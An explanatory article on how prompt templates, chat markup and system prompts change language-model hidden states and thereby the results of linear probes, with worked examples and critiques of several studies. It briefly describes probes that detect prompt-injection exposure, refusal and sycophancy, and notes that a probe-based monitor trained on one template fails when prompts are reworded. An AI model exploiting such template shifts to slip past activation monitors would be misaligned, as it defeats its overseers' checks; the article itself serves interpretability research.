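# Prompt templates and chat formatting in probing experiments

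## What a template is and what a probe reads through it

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called vectors, which it uses to predict the next word. Probing is a method for finding out what information these vectors contain. A researcher runs many texts through a trained model, saves some of the internal vectors, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of each text from its vector alone, such as whether a statement is true or whether a request is harmful. The model itself doesn't change. If the classifier does well on texts outside its training set, the vectors carry information about the property or about something correlated with it.

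To get the vectors, the researcher puts each text into an input string, which usually contains more than the text of interest. The string may include solved examples before a statement, a question after it, or the special markers that models trained for conversation use to separate speakers. This surrounding material is the template. The model processes it along with the text, so the vectors can depend on it too.

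### Hidden states, probes and scores

Models process text as tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A transformer, the standard design for language models, passes every token through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds one vector per token, called the hidden state. To probe a model, a researcher chooses a layer and a token position and saves the hidden state there for every input. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) writes the result as a table with n rows and d columns, where n is the number of inputs and d is the length of each vector. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses 29 vectors of 2,048 numbers for each question, one from the input embedding and one from each of 28 layers, all at the last token of the prompt.

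A linear probe is about the simplest classifier that can use such a vector. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, train one to detect whether the latest tool result in an AI agent's input contains a planted instruction. It computes

p = sigmoid(w · h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of d weights, b is a single number, and p is the probability that the input has the property. Training adjusts w and b so that p is high for positive examples and low for negative ones. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of hidden states, and w · h measures how far a state lies along it.

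Researchers favour linear probes because a linear classifier has little capacity to compute the property itself. A good score therefore suggests that the state already held the property in an accessible form, but *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* acknowledges that the probe's simplicity does not guarantee this. A good score also does not show whether the model uses the direction w to produce its output.

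Accuracy is the share of examples that the probe labels correctly, usually with a threshold of p = 0.5. It should be compared with a baseline, such as always giving the more common answer. In the training data that Dong and colleagues collected for one of their models, GLM-5.2, only 16.3% of the examples were positive, so a probe that always answered no would be 83.7% accurate. For this reason, many papers report AUROC, the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

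A probe can have a perfect AUROC and still misclassify examples. Suppose that two positive examples have scores w · h + b of 2 and 3, and two negative examples have scores of −1 and 1. Every positive outranks every negative, so AUROC is 1. But the threshold p = 0.5 corresponds to a score of 0, so the probe misclassifies the negative example with a score of 1, and accuracy is 75%. A template that shifts all the scores by the same amount can therefore greatly reduce accuracy without changing AUROC.

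### The other thing called a probe

Research on social bias uses "probe" in a different sense. In that field, a "template-based probe" is a test sentence with a slot in it, and researchers measure the model's answer. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2026) studies probes of this kind. An earlier version, *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (2024), gives the procedure for prompted models, which doesn't use hidden states. The researchers put a racial adjective into the slot, ask whether the sentiment of the text is negative, neutral or positive, let the model write at most three tokens, and search those tokens for one of the three words. If they find none, they choose a label at random.

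Template wording affects results in that field too. Kohankhaki and colleagues found that models classified text about White people as negative at elevated rates. They suspect the templates are the cause, because ordinary writing seldom states that someone is White and a sentence that does is unusual.

An experiment can contain both a linear probe and a scored answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) injects one of nine sentences into the model's internal activations. A nine-way linear probe then uses the hidden state at the last prompt token to predict which sentence was injected. The model's own answer is the label from 1 to 9 that scores highest at the same token, and it can differ from the probe's prediction. From here on, "probe" means the trained classifier.

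### One statement in five renderings

The content of an input is the part the experiment is about, such as a statement, a review or a conversation. The template is the fixed text and markup around it. Templates often have two layers. The *chat templates* page in the manual for lm-evaluation-harness, a widely used testing tool, separates the textual format (question, choices, cue for an answer) from the chat template, which wraps the result in the model's conversation markers. An experimenter can vary either layer without changing the other.

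The table shows one statement written in five ways, with words in place of the special markers. The chat rows follow the layout of the Qwen models, whose assistant header ends in a newline.

| Rendering | The input, in order | Last token | What the model predicts there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | Lyon is a city in France. | the full stop | whatever might follow in a document: another sentence, a line break, the end |
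| With a question | Lyon is a city in France. Is this statement true or false? Answer: | the colon | "True" or "False", most likely |
| With two solved examples | Oslo is a city in Norway. Answer: True. Lima is a city in Kenya. Answer: False. Lyon is a city in France. Answer: | the colon | "True" or "False", in the style of the examples |
| As a user turn | user header; Lyon is a city in France.; end-of-turn marker; assistant header | the newline of the assistant header | the first word of a reply to someone who has volunteered a fact |
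| With a system prompt as well | system header; You are a strict fact-checker.; end-of-turn marker; then everything in the row above | the newline of the assistant header | the first word of a fact-checker's reply |

All five inputs contain the same six words and full stop. But a probe on the last token reads from a full stop in one input, a colon in two and a newline in two. Even the inputs that end in the same token have different text before it.

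The prediction column matters because the model computes its next-token scores from the last token's top-layer hidden state in one linear step, so that state must contain whatever the model needs to choose the next token. A verdict on the statement helps predict what follows "Answer:", so we can expect a model that can judge the statement to have computed its verdict by then. The verdict may also be present after the bare full stop, but predicting the next token there doesn't require it.

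Bare text and chat-templated prompts suit different experiments. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) probes the last token, generally punctuation, of bare sentences. It uses only base models, which have not been trained for conversation, because instruction tuning changes next-token predictions in ways that would complicate the comparison. *Structured but Silent* (2026) probes the final prompt token of queries formatted in each model's own chat template.

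### What left-to-right attention implies

Tokens exchange information through attention, and in nearly all current text-generating models attention runs one way. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for token t at layer l as

h_t^l = h_t^(l−1) + Attn^l(x_t) + MLP^l(x_t)

The attention term depends only on tokens 1 to t, and the MLP term is a small network that works on one position at a time. Since this holds at every layer, no information from later tokens can reach h_t.

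An input can be split into a prefix a, the content c and a suffix b. The hidden states on the tokens of c depend only on a and c, so changing the suffix does not affect them. The states on the tokens of b depend on all three.

In the table, the bare statement and the statement with a question have identical hidden states on "Lyon is a city in France." at every layer, apart from rounding. This requires the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, to split the words the same way in both. Some tokenizers fuse a full stop with a line break after it, which changes the last content token. The solved examples and the system prompt come before the statement, so they can change its hidden states. Chat markup puts the user header before the content, where it can change the content's states, and the assistant header after it, where it can't.

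The position of a question matters as much as its wording. Putting "Is the following statement true?" before a statement can change how the model processes it. If the question comes after the statement, the model's hidden states for the statement don't change, so a probe that reads the statement's final full stop gives exactly the same score as it would without the question. If appending a question improves a last-token probe, the improvement comes from reading a new position, where the model has processed the question as well as the statement.

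Moving a probe by a few tokens can change what it detects. Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the markup that follows it, in three chat models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Hidden states at both positions can reflect the whole instruction, but they grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful at the first position and by whether the model refused at the second. A researcher trying to probe for harmfulness at the later position could easily have ended up with a probe for refusal.

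Some researchers instead pool over many tokens, by averaging the states or taking the highest score. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares last-token scoring, which it uses in its main experiments, with pooled variants. The template still affects the measurement when states or scores are pooled. If the pool covers the whole input, every template token contributes its own state.

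### The anatomy of chat markup

A chat model is still a program that continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that software turns the list of messages into one long string before the model gets it, and that the markers in that string are a convention the model learned in training. The guide shows two chat models that use different markers even though both were built on the same Mistral base model. Base models may have no such convention, so Dong and colleagues switched to a plain-text dialogue format when they ran their inputs through base versions of two models.

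Gemma 4, an open-weight model family from Google, is a convenient example. The sample dialogue in Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* is a single string that consists of these pieces in order:

| Piece of the string | Function |
|---|---|
| turn-opening marker, the word "system", newline | role header |
| You are a helpful assistant. | system prompt |
| turn-closing marker, newline | end of turn |
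| turn-opening marker, the word "user", newline | role header |
| Hello. | user's message |
| turn-closing marker | end of turn |

To prompt a reply, the string also needs an assistant header, which is a turn-opening marker followed by the word "model". Hugging Face's software adds this header only when the programmer sets an option. Hugging Face warns that without the header, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying. The option also determines whether a last-token probe reads at the end of the user's turn or the start of the model's.

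The header's last character needs checking because sources differ on whether it is a newline. Google's printed Gemma 4 prompts end at the word "model", but a user's printout of the tokenizer's output, posted in a discussion titled *prompt template*, has a newline after it. For earlier Gemma models, Google defines the header as including the newline but omits it from the end of a sample prompt. Someone who copies the sample by hand will read one token earlier than someone who generates the prompt with the software.

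In *Many Are My Names* (2026), Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues examined the five tokens between turns in Gemma 3: the end-of-turn marker, a newline, the start-of-turn marker, the word "model" and a final newline. They broke the hidden states down into separate features and filtered out those that were rare, uninformative or tied to the literal wording of the prompt. The final newline has no meaning of its own, but it is the last token before the reply, and it accounted for 18 of the remaining features at layer 9, 83 at layer 17 and 90 at layer 22.

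What comes directly after the header also differs between models. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models produce their output in channels, one for reasoning and one for the final answer. In OpenAI's format guide, a prompt ends with the word "assistant", and the model next produces a marker that announces a channel. A probe on that last prompt token reads the state before a formatting step, and the answer may be hundreds of tokens away. Qwen3 has a switch for its reasoning mode, and *Structured but Silent* turns reasoning off to keep the procedure the same across models. But this changes the prompt. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), the template then writes an empty reasoning block after the assistant header, so the last token is the end of that block.

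Some templates also insert text that the experimenter never wrote. According to Hugging Face, Qwen2.5 has a default system prompt that gives the model's name, says Alibaba Cloud created it and describes it as a helpful assistant. Qwen's *核心概念*, the core-concepts page of the model's documentation, confirms that Qwen3 and later models have no default system prompt. A script that supplies only a user message therefore produces a system prompt for Qwen2.5 but not for Qwen3. The recommended system message for gpt-oss includes an identity, a knowledge cutoff, a reasoning level and the current date. If software fills in the date, the same content recorded on two different days produces two different strings. Asimov Addendum's *Chat Templates* adds that gpt-oss receives a developer's "system" message as a "developer" message, while the actual system message holds configuration.

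A smaller mistake is to render the string first and tokenize it afterwards, which can add the special start token twice. Earlier Gemma models have only user and model roles, so a system prompt has to go inside the user's turn, and the table's last rendering has no exact equivalent. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) attempts to measure how much a system prompt changes the states in 17 models.

### The roles a template can play

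A template may be only a nuisance, when the property being probed belongs to the content and the surrounding words just shift the model's hidden states. It may serve as elicitation, with a question at the end that gets the model to work out something it otherwise wouldn't. If the positive examples use one layout and the negative examples use another, the template is a confound, and a probe can score well without detecting the property. In some experiments the template is the source of the labels, because the researcher tells the model to be honest in half the inputs and deceptive in the other half, then trains the probe to tell the halves apart. The template can also be part of the meaning, as when a system prompt forbids a topic and so turns an innocent question into a request to break the rules.

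## How a template moves hidden states

Changing a template can shift the hidden states of all contents by the same amount, or move them differently depending on the content. A uniform shift is easy to measure and undo, but uneven movement is harder to correct and can reduce a probe to chance accuracy even though the states still encode the property.

Suppose a researcher puts every content x into every template t and saves one hidden state, h(t,x), for each combination. Each state is then the sum of four vectors:

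h(t,x) = m + a_t + b_x + c_tx

The vector m is the average of all the states. The offset a_t is the average state under template t, minus m, so it captures what the template does to every content alike. The content effect b_x is the average state of content x across all templates, minus m. The interaction c_tx is what remains, which is the effect template t has on content x in particular.

Any collection of states fits this formula, so we learn nothing about language models from the fit alone. Experiments have to measure how large the interaction c_tx is. If it is zero everywhere, switching from one template to another moves every state by the same vector. The size of the interaction depends on which contents and templates the researcher included. A template could add the same offset to the states of all short factual statements and still interact strongly with negated ones.

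Statisticians know this arithmetic as a two-way analysis of variance, or ANOVA. With N contents and T templates, the total squared distance of the states from m splits exactly into three parts:

Σ|h(t,x) − m|² = N Σ|a_t|² + T Σ|b_x|² + Σ|c_tx|²

Dividing each part by the total gives the share of the variation due to offset, content and interaction. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (2023) used a similar decomposition, with a token's position and its surrounding text as the two factors. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) measures the share of variance that remains once the task and the current token are both fixed. In its three experiments, little variance remained late in a long context. The token's effect matters for templates because a new template often changes the token that a probe reads.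 But fixing both task and token also removes any interaction between them, so the paper uses a separate ANOVA to test whether their effects add.

These shares describe the whole state, while a linear probe uses only one direction in it. Putting the four parts into the probe's score gives

w · h(t,x) + b = (w · m + b) + w · a_t + w · b_x + w · c_tx

The template adds the same number, w · a_t, to every score. If the offset a_t is perpendicular to w, that number is zero and the probe's scores don't change, however far the states have moved. A much smaller offset along w can push every example over the threshold.

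### A worked example

In this example, hidden states have only two coordinates, and a probe labels a statement true when the first coordinate is above 0. A researcher trained the probe under template A and applies it unchanged under templates B and C. Each template has one true and one false statement.

| Template | True statement | False statement | Accuracy | AUROC within the template | Accuracy after centring |
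|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| B | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | 50% | 1 | 100% |
| C | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | 50% | 0.5 | 50% |

Template B adds (3, 0) to both states. Both first coordinates are now positive, so the probe labels both statements true, and only one label is correct. The true statement still scores higher than the false one, so AUROC within B is 1.

If the researcher pools A and B before computing AUROC, the true statements score 1 and 4 and the false ones score −1 and 2. Three of the four true–false pairs are in the right order. The exception is the true statement from A, which scores lower than the false statement from B. Pooled AUROC is therefore 0.75, although it is 1 within each template. Such a gap usually means that the templates have shifted the scores relative to each other.

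Per-template centring removes this shift by subtracting each template's average state from the states under that template. The average under B is (3, 0), so the two states return to (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the old probe works again. In the formula, centring removes m and a_t and leaves b_x and c_tx.

Template C turns the line between the two statements by 90 degrees. Both statements now have a first coordinate of 0, so the probe gives them the same score and AUROC is 0.5. Centring changes nothing, because the average under C is already (0, 0). A new probe that used the second coordinate would still separate the statements perfectly. The old probe doesn't transfer to template C, and a researcher who looked only at its score could wrongly conclude that the model no longer represents truth under that template.

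Training on both templates can solve this problem. Averaged over A and C, the true statement lies at (0.5, 0.5) and the false one at (−0.5, −0.5). A probe that adds the two coordinates gives 1 to both true statements and −1 to both false ones. Its direction matches the content effect b_x, which the templates share, and the interaction doesn't affect its score. But templates may not share such a direction. If a template put true statements at (−1, 0) and false ones at (1, 0), its states would coincide with those of template A with the labels reversed, and no probe could classify both templates correctly.

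Some interactions don't cause the probe to make errors. For example, a template that halves the distance between the statements, putting them at (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), has a nonzero interaction term because it moves the two states in opposite directions, but the original probe still classifies both correctly. With real data, where the states of true statements are spread out, the smaller gap would cause more errors.

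### Subtracting the offset in practice

Centring requires a batch of inputs written in the new template, because a single input gives no estimate of the average. The inputs don't need to be labelled, but the result depends on the mix of true and false statements among them. If 90% of the statements under template B were true, the average would be (3.8, 0), and centring would put the true statements at 0.2 instead of 1. Even a small spread around 0.2 would then put many of them below the threshold. If every example under a template has the same label, centring removes the property along with the offset.

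An older method estimates a template's effect by running the template without any content. *PromptBERT* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2022) used it to improve sentence embeddings, which are single vectors that represent a whole sentence. It used BERT, an earlier kind of language model that fills in blanks and attends in both directions. Each sentence was put into a template such as `This sentence: "[X]" means [MASK].`, and the hidden state at `[MASK]` served as the embedding.

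They scored embeddings by how well the similarities between them matched human judgements, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. Placing the blank directly after the sentence scored 39.34 on the development set, while the template above scored 73.44. To remove the template's own contribution, they ran the template without a sentence, kept its tokens at the positions they had when the sentence was present, and subtracted the resulting hidden state from the original one.

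Without further training, subtraction lowered the score slightly, from 67.85 to 67.43. It helped during contrastive training, in which Jiang and colleagues wrote each sentence in two templates and trained the model to give the two versions similar embeddings. Subtraction then raised the average score over ten runs from 78.19 to 78.54 for BERT and from 78.17 to 79.15 for RoBERTa, a related model.

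The raw state may not have improved because an empty template is itself an unusual input. Under the decomposition, its state contains m and a_t, but also the effect of empty content and the interaction between that content and the template, so subtracting it differs from subtracting the average over real sentences. The gain in training was small, and later results cast doubt on whether subtraction was necessary. *Unveiling Key Aspects of Fine-Tuning in Sentence Embeddings* (2024) reported 78.86 with subtraction and 78.61 without it, then reached 78.93 without it by adding a different training penalty. The 78.86 also equals the best of the ten runs in the original work, which averaged 78.54, so the difference between the scores with and without subtraction could be noise.

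*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) trained probes to distinguish several modes of sycophancy, a model's tendency to please its user at the expense of accuracy. The training inputs had a system prompt that gave the model a persona, and the test inputs had none. The probes transferred badly when applied directly. The paper attributes this to the persona prompt, which had added a shared offset to the hidden states of all the modes.

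Standardizing the two sets of inputs separately partly restored transfer. For each coordinate, this means subtracting that set's average and dividing by its standard deviation. At layer 22, the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's detections that are correct with the share of cases it finds, was 0.95 for the best of three modes and 0.72 for the worst. At layer 18, the corresponding scores were 0.74 and 0.42.

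*Gotta Catch them all* suggests that the persona prompt also rotated or rescaled the differences between the modes. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects stretching along individual coordinates, but not a rotation like the one in template C. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. The persona-free set contains only 80 scenarios, so some of the shortfall may be sampling error.

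### Looking for interaction

One way to test for interaction is to train a new probe under each template and compare the directions. If a template adds the same vector to every state, the new probe will have the same w as before and only the constant b will change. A different w therefore suggests that the template has also changed how the contents differ from one another. Researchers usually compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

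*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that an instruction to judge whether a statement is true changes the direction a truth probe learns. To check whether any added text would do the same, the researchers wrote two control templates with as many tokens as one of these instructions. Truth probes trained successfully under both controls, but in most layers their directions had low cosine similarity to those of probes trained on bare statements. The similarity was still higher than for the instructions about truth.

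Text unrelated to judging truth thus appears to have interacted with the statements. The evidence is limited, however, because hidden states have thousands of coordinates, and many different directions may separate a limited set of statements about equally well. Two probes trained on different halves of the data from one template could also have a fairly low cosine similarity, and that comparison would give a baseline. The control templates also left the probes' generalization to other tasks about the same as it was without a template. A researcher who wants to reuse a probe could test this more directly by centring the states under each template, applying the old probe, and measuring how much AUROC it still loses.

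### Recognizing a template from the states

Even trivial changes to a prompt's layout clearly alter a model's hidden states. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) showed this for LLaMA-2-7B in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, varying only punctuation, spacing, capitalization and numbering style. For example, one format might use "Passage:" where another used "PASSAGE:".

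For each of 31 tasks, they wrote 1,000 examples in ten such formats and saved the last-layer state just before the model's answer. They reduced each state from 4,096 coordinates to 100, keeping the directions along which the states varied most. Then they trained a classifier made of decision trees to identify the format, using 800 states from each format for training and the remaining 200 for testing. It was at least 98% accurate on every task, compared with 10% for guessing.

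The classifier could reach high accuracy even if each format only added its own fixed vector to all its hidden states, because the states would then form ten groups that are easy to tell apart. A probe for some other property would still work equally well in all ten formats if those vectors were perpendicular to the probe's weight vector w. The result therefore shows that the format can be detected from the hidden states, but not whether a change of format would disturb a probe.

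Sclar and colleagues found that tasks whose formats were easier to tell apart using only the top two directions tended to show a wider range of answer accuracy across formats. The correlation was moderate, at 0.424 with one solved example in the prompt and 0.555 with five. It concerns the accuracy of the model's own answers, so it doesn't directly predict how a probe would behave.

### Measuring the effect of system prompts

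In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Muhammad Usama and Dong Eui Chang measured how system prompts affect hidden states in 17 chat models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the broadest such measurement so far. They ran 100 queries through each model, once with no system prompt and once with each of 20 system prompts. They then compared the hidden states on the same query, layer by layer, using centred kernel alignment (CKA).

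CKA compares two sets of states by asking whether the items in them are arranged in the same way relative to one another. Let X be a table of hidden states with one row per token, recorded without the system prompt, and let Y hold the states for the same tokens with it. First, subtract from each column its own average. Then compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This equals the cosine similarity between two tables of token-to-token inner products, one for each set of states. A CKA of 1 means that the relations among the tokens are the same, up to overall scale.

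Usama and Chang averaged CKA over the 100 queries and counted a layer as changed if the average fell below 0.95. As a check, they split data from a single prompt in half, and CKA between the halves averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003. They report that the cut-off is about 300 standard deviations below that average, but calculating from their printed numbers gives about 16, which is still ample. The next table shows the share of layers that changed, averaged over the 14 models with at most 14 billion parameters.

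| System prompts | Example | Layers changed | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | a Shakespearean actor who replies in verse | 50.3% | 19.5 |
| Format | replies in bullet points only | 44.5% | 14.2 |
| Domain | a cardiologist | 26.2% | 24.5 |
| Safety | refuse requests related to violence | 7.3% | 9.2 |
| Minimal | Respond to the user. | 4.9% | 9.7 |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts averaged 15.0 tokens and the persona prompts 13.8. Within the persona group, prompts that asked for a style further from the model's usual one changed more layers. The actor prompt changed 61.2% of layers, and the kindergarten teacher prompt changed 36.2%. Averaged over all 20 prompts, the share of layers changed ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B.

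Part of that difference may come from the chat templates. Six of the 17 models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, whose chat template includes a default system prompt. If Usama and Chang produced their baseline by sending only a user message, the Qwen baseline already contained a system prompt, and the other prompts replaced it. That could make the effect of those prompts look smaller than in models whose baseline had no system prompt.

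The low figures for safety prompts need particular care because CKA cannot detect an offset. It subtracts each column's average, which removes any vector that the system prompt adds to every token. CKA also ignores rotations. If the two statements in the worked example are the rows of X and Y, CKA is exactly 1 both between templates A and B and between A and C. Yet a probe trained under A drops to 50% accuracy under B or C.

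Usama and Chang's use of CKA hides even more, because they centred the states over the tokens of one query at a time. Suppose a system prompt moves all the tokens of one query in one direction and all the tokens of another query in a different direction. This interaction between template and content could easily disrupt a probe that compares queries, but centring within each query removes it before CKA is calculated. A CKA near 1 means that the tokens of a query kept their arrangement relative to one another, but a probe's scores could still change greatly.

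CKA also responds weakly to small changes. The paper proves that the drop in CKA below 1 grows with the square of the change in the centred states, so a change half as large lowers CKA by about a quarter as much.

In a second experiment, Usama and Chang confirmed that the safety prompts affected the states. For each query, they took the state at each layer with a system prompt and subtracted the state without one. They then trained a linear classifier to predict the prompt's category from this difference. Mean accuracy across the 14 smaller models was 97.8%, compared with 21% by chance, and it exceeded 85% at every layer, including layers where CKA was near 1.

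They conclude that models encode safety prompts without restructuring their computation in response. An offset would explain both results more simply. Subtracting two states for the same query cancels m and b_x, which leaves the classifier with the difference between two offsets plus some interaction. If the system prompt caused only an offset, all 100 differences for that prompt would be identical, so the classifier's task would be easy and CKA would stay at 1. An offset also doesn't imply that the model ignores the prompt. In activation steering, researchers change a model's behaviour by adding one fixed vector to its states, and CKA at the layer where they add it would be 1.

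The 97.8% also depends on how the experiment divided the data. It used five-fold cross-validation on 1,900 samples from 100 queries and 19 prompts, so each fifth of the data served once as the test set while the classifier trained on the rest. The paper doesn't mention keeping all the samples from one prompt in the same fold. With an ordinary split, the classifier would train on about 80 of a prompt's 100 samples before being tested on the others. It could then learn to recognize 19 individual prompts and assign each to its category, without finding anything that safety prompts have in common. To show that the states encode the category, the experiment would have to test the classifier on prompts it hadn't seen in training.

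CKA also has difficulty with the direction of a change. One of the four prompts in the safety group removes restrictions instead of imposing them. Its layer-by-layer CKA profile correlated at 0.997 with that of the restrictive prompts, and Usama and Chang take this as evidence that the two kinds of instruction engage nearly identical pathways. But two prompts that shifted the states in opposite directions would also have matching profiles. Cosine similarity between the uncentred states does respond to offsets, and its correlation with CKA in the same study was only 0.03. The paper treats cosine as a negative control, but we would also expect the two measures to disagree if many of the changes were offsets.

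The evidence is stronger for the layers where CKA fell. Usama and Chang took the five layers with the lowest CKA in each model and replaced their states with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the output more than the same replacement at the five layers with the highest CKA. They measured the change on ten programming queries, using the share of output lines that looked like code. This measure suits persona and format prompts, which can turn code into prose or verse, but it is a poor test of safety prompts, which should have little effect on a programming request such as reversing a string.

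### What the states on chat markup hold

A chat template also adds tokens whose hidden states a probe can read. Danilov and colleagues showed that the final newline before a Gemma 3 reply holds many meaningful features, even though the template tokens are the same in every conversation. Two other studies show more clearly what information these positions hold.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B at layer 13 using a crosscoder, a tool that describes the states of two models with one shared dictionary of features. Some features contributed to the chat model's states but hardly at all to the base model's. Some of these chat-only features responded to harmful requests, to false claims by the user or to questions about the model's own feelings. About 40% of the chat-only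 features were active mainly on template tokens.

A feature can be active at a token without affecting the output, so they also ran a causal test. They took the base model's layer-13 states, replaced only those on template tokens with the chat model's states, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Then they measured how far the next-token predictions were from those of the unmodified chat model. In a separate run, adding the more chat-specific half of the features at all tokens closed about half of this gap over the first few tokens of the reply. Replacing the states on template tokens alone closed as much of the gap or slightly more.

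Much of the difference between this chat model and its base version is therefore concentrated at the markup, although a considerable part lies elsewhere. Minder and colleagues studied the middle layer of small models, and they couldn't distinguish new features from old ones that had become active in new places with their method. The result suggests that a state on the assistant header may hold very different information in a chat model than in its base model, even if both receive the same string.

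The information in a hidden state can also change between the end of the user's instruction and the end of the markup. Zhao and colleagues found that it shifts from harmfulness to refusal. Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and accept harmless ones, so in ordinary data a probe for either property would look like a probe for the other. To separate the two, the method relies on cases where a model accepts a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

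They first averaged the states of two typical groups, refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones, to get two reference points at each layer. For each exceptional request they then computed

s = cos(h, average of refused harmful) − cos(h, average of accepted harmless)

A positive s means the state is closer to the refused harmful group. At the last token of the instruction, harmful requests that the model had accepted mostly had positive values, and harmless requests that it had refused mostly had negative ones, so the states reflected whether the request was harmful. At the last markup token, the signs reversed, so the states reflected whether the model refused. The reversal appeared in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. The comparison uses averages over the accepted harmful requests and over the refused harmless ones, so individual requests could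 have the opposite sign.

The requests regrouped between the end of the instruction and the assistant header, so the markup must do more than add a fixed vector to the hidden state. A fixed vector would have kept the requests in the same positions relative to one another, and centring the states at each token would have made a harmfulness probe usable at both. A researcher who moves a probe from the instruction to the assistant header therefore has to retrain it, and needs exceptional cases like these in the test data to find out which property the new probe detects.

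## How far probe results change with wording and chat markup

Template sensitivity is how much a probe's score varies when the template changes but the content doesn't. Template transfer is a probe's score on templates not in its training data. A probe can have low sensitivity and still transfer poorly, because researchers often measure sensitivity by training a new probe for each template, while transfer tests reuse an existing probe.

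Three kinds of experiment are common. In a same-template test, the researcher trains a probe on one template, tests it on new content in that template, and repeats this for every template. In a mixed-template test, the researcher trains one probe on inputs from all the templates and scores it on each template. In an unseen-template test, the researcher trains the probe on some templates and scores it on others.

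The two-coordinate example in the previous section shows how much probe results can differ between templates. Template B shifted template A's states sideways, and template C rotated them by 90 degrees.

| Experiment | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B | Accuracy on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same-template: a new probe for each | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed-template: one probe trained on all three, with per-template centring | 100% | 100% | 100% |
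| Unseen-template: probe trained on A only | (training template) | 50% | 50% |
| Unseen-template: probe trained on A only, with per-template centring | (training template) | 100% | 50% |

The same-template test shows perfect accuracy with no spread because each new probe is trained on its own template and can use whatever direction separates the statements there. The probe trained on template A uses the same direction on every template. Someone who reported only the top row could therefore call the representation stable, even though a monitor built on template A would fail when someone reworded the prompt.

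If a probe scores low on the template it was trained on, the property is hard to read from the states that template produces. A low score on an unseen template may only mean that the template changed where the property is encoded, as template C did.

### Contrast-consistent search

The best-known early figures on template sensitivity come from contrast-consistent search (CCS), a way of training a truth probe without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) developed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to find out what a model knows when people can't supply the right answers. The method relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

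CCS turns each yes-or-no question into two inputs, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", and saves the hidden state at the last token of each. The two groups of states differ in an obvious way because their inputs end in different words, so CCS subtracts each group's average from the states in that group. Burns and colleagues did this separately for each prompt template. This is the per-template centring of the previous section, with the answer word treated as part of the template.

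A linear probe then assigns each input a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimizes the average over all questions of

L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to nearly 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the loss includes a second term that is small only when at least one of the probabilities is near 0. With p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

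CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and predicts "yes" if the average is above 0.5. The loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy on each test set.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. Each dataset was formatted with 8 to 13 prompt templates, nine on average. The standard deviation of accuracy across prompts was calculated for each model and dataset, then averaged. The table gives means over five models, excluding T0 because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets.

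| Method | Mean accuracy | Spread across prompts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer (zero-shot) | 62.8% | 6.9 |
| Model's own answer, calibrated | 67.2% | 6.1 |
| CCS | 71.2% | 3.2 |
| CCS trained on all ten datasets together | 71.5% | 3.7 |
| Supervised linear probe | 83.7% | 2.4 |

Burns and colleagues concluded that CCS halves prompt sensitivity. Calibration moves the threshold until half of the model's answers are positive, which corrects for a prompt that pushes every answer the same way. The spread in the calibrated row is only 0.8 points smaller than without calibration, so such pushes can't account for much of the variation in the model's answers.

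The figure for CCS doesn't measure transfer to new prompts. Burns and colleagues trained each CCS probe on all the prompts for a dataset, then scored it on new examples with the same prompts. In this mixed-template test, a probe can succeed by finding a direction that the nine prompts share but a tenth might not.

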